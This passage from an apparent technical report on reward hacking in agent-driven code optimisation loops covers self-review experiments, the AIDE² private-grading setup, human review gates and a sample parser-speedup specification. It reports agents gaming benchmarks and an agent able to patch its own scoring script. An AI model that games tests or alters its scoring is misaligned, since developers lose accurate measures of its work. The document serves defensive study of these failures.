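Whether a strict statistical test is worth using depends on the amount of data. Hu and Tang found that a significance test made the final result worse, and Sun and colleagues saw the same with a conventional correction for multiple tests. The correction limited the improvement to 2.35 points with 2,000 cases but allowed 6.90 with 10,000. A developer with few test cases may do better with a simple rule during the search and one careful measurement at the end. Repeating a measurement doesn't help if the benchmark itself is wrong, since FRE's shortcuts would have looked just as fast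 on every run.

### End-to-end benchmarks and early stopping

End-to-end benchmarks, such as the training runs Zhao and colleagues used to test GPU kernels, reveal parts that are fast only when run on their own. These benchmarks are slow and can miss small real gains, so a loop might run one after every few accepted changes.

Early stopping limits the damage when false gains accumulate late in a search, as they did in Zhao and colleagues' kernel study. In SpecBench, the typical gap for Codex and Claude Code also started smaller and grew later in the search.

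Knowing when to stop is difficult because the visible score can't show it, and constantly checking the held-out score makes that score less reliable. Some long searches are also worthwhile, as the 24-hour runs in *AutoResearchExam* showed. A reasonable compromise is to fix a maximum number of experiments and accepted changes, and stop sooner if an occasional end-to-end test shows no further gain.

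### Asking the agent to criticise itself

Having the agent look for its own reward hacking takes fewer resources. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the study appended to the SpecBench paper. At certain points, they showed the model the history of the search, including code changes and scores, and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it answered yes, the loop added that warning to later prompts. The score and the tests stayed the same.

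In three settings the review happened at random after each step, with a probability of 10%, 15% or 20%. In another, it happened whenever a version beat the previous best. The table shows the share of optimisations that counted as reward hacking:

| When the model reviewed its work | GPU kernels | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
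| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

It is hard to see why 15% would work when 10% and 20% don't. The three random settings average 74.3% for kernels and 45.4% for ALE-Bench, both close to the rates with no review, so the good result at 15% may be partly luck. Reviewing each new best score lowered hacking by 19 points on kernels but raised it by 21 on ALE-Bench. The ALE-Bench figures come from only ten problems, but a safeguard that might increase hacking shouldn't be used to decide which changes a loop keeps.

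### Agents selected by results they can't see

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (September 2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result without aiming for it. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent running on Gemini 3 Flash improves code on a set of tasks. In the outer loop, another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, rewrites the research agent's program.

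The two loops use different signals. The research agent sees a public score for each task. Once it has used up its budget, the system grades its chosen solutions on private data, and the outer loop keeps a rewrite of the agent only if the average private grade improves. An agent that overfits the public score should get a poor grade, and the outer loop should discard it. Every version gets the same budget, so none can get a better grade by using a larger one.

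In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on GPU kernels, which had not been used in the selection. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast on its own but crashed in training or kept less than half of that speedup there. The reward hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the one from step 85. An agent that the company's staff had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

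These percentages come from 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the fall is from 21 cases to 12. The final agent beat the human-built one by three cases. The 55% isn't comparable with the 78.5% in the earlier study, which used a different definition and longer searches.

The separated signals are a plausible cause, but the study doesn't establish this. No comparison run selected agents by their public scores. The accepted rewrites also changed several things at once. The final agent explores more varied approaches, uses much shorter prompts, and reminds the model that its solutions will be scored on a private test. A new rule to avoid lucky high scores can't be the cause, because it never changed which solution the agent chose. Nobody removed the other changes one at a time to measure their effects, and the hacking rates come from a single line of agents.

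The final agent also contains a patch for a scoring script that had crashed whenever one test case failed. This fix was helpful, but an agent that can change how it is scored could also use that access to inflate its results.

A developer can copy the basic arrangement by letting the agent work on visible tests while a script uses private tests to choose between versions. The private tests will gradually become less reliable with repeated use, and one lucky result can still misdirect the search.

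### Human review at chosen points

Human review is most useful before the loop starts, when somebody can question the score itself, and before anyone merges the result. A sudden jump in the score, like the one from the lookup-table "compiler", is also worth reviewing.

The review also has to be able to stop a change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where a change can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where the decision controls what happens next. On GitHub, for example, a team can block merging until a named person approves. The team can test the gate by submitting a bad change, rejecting it, and confirming that the merge fails.

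### A loop that speeds up a parser

The following invented specification combines these safeguards. Its numbers are starting points, and nobody has tested this exact combination. In the example, a company has a Rust parser that reads JSON order files from its customers. The parser is correct but slow, and takes up 40% of the time of a nightly import.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Access | The agent edits only the parser's source files, in a fresh copy of the project with no internet access. The script runs its own copies of the tests and benchmark. |
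| Score | Total time to parse 200 files from last month, using the median of 15 timings that alternate with the current best version |
| Keep a change if | It beats the current best by more than the noise threshold and stays within every limit |
| Limits, compared with the original parser | Identical results on valid and invalid files; no group of files more than 3% slower; memory and startup time at most 5% higher; no new `unsafe` code; no function more complex than the worst existing one; at most 300 added lines |
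| Held-out workloads | Set A has 100 files from other customers, and the script checks it after every fourth kept change. Set B has 100 files that the team collects after the loop ends. |
| Stop at | 1.5 times the original speed, 12 kept changes, 60 experiments, 15 experiments in a row without a kept change, or a failed check on set A |
| Before merging | One engineer reads the combined change and approves or rejects it |

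The score is a total time because a geometric mean would reward a huge speedup on one tiny file. Before each timing, the script changes the names and numbers in the files and starts a new process, so stored answers from an earlier run are useless.

The script first sets the noise threshold by timing the unchanged parser against itself 200 times and taking the apparent gain that only 1% of those comparisons exceed. If none of the 60 experiments changed the parser's speed, the loop would still have about a 45% chance of keeping at least one, which is one reason for the final test on set B.

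The old parser supplies the right answer for any input, so correctness is easy to check. For each version that beats the threshold, the script generates 100,000 new files and compares the two parsers' results. Half of the files are damaged, with missing brackets, impossible numbers or text that stops halfway, to avoid repeating the blind spot of Claude's C Compiler. If the parsers never disagree, the rate of disagreement on files like these is probably below 3 in 100,000. Using new files each time also prevents the loop from fitting the parser to particular test files, as it could with a fixed set.

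A version passes the check on set A if it shows at least half of the gain it shows on the visible files. The agent doesn't see the score. The loop never gets more than three yes-or-no answers from set A, so it has very little to fit. If a check fails, the script restores the last version that passed, then stops.

The engineer first runs the benchmark once by hand and checks how it measures time, as Luu did with FRE. The engineer then reads the combined change, starting with the edit that gave the largest speedup, and checks whether each speedup depends on something that happens to be true of last month's files. With at most 300 added lines, this should take about an hour. The engineer also reads any reports from the agent that a test is wrong, and tries to explain the new code to a colleague without a model's help.

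The nightly import comes next. If the parser is 1.5 times as fast, the whole import should run about 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/1.5), or 1.15, times as fast. A much smaller gain means that the benchmark files don't represent the real work or that the new parser slows something else down.

The team uses set B last, and only once. If the gain mostly disappears on set B, the engineer rejects the change. The team can show the set B files to the agent and try again, but then has to collect a new set B.
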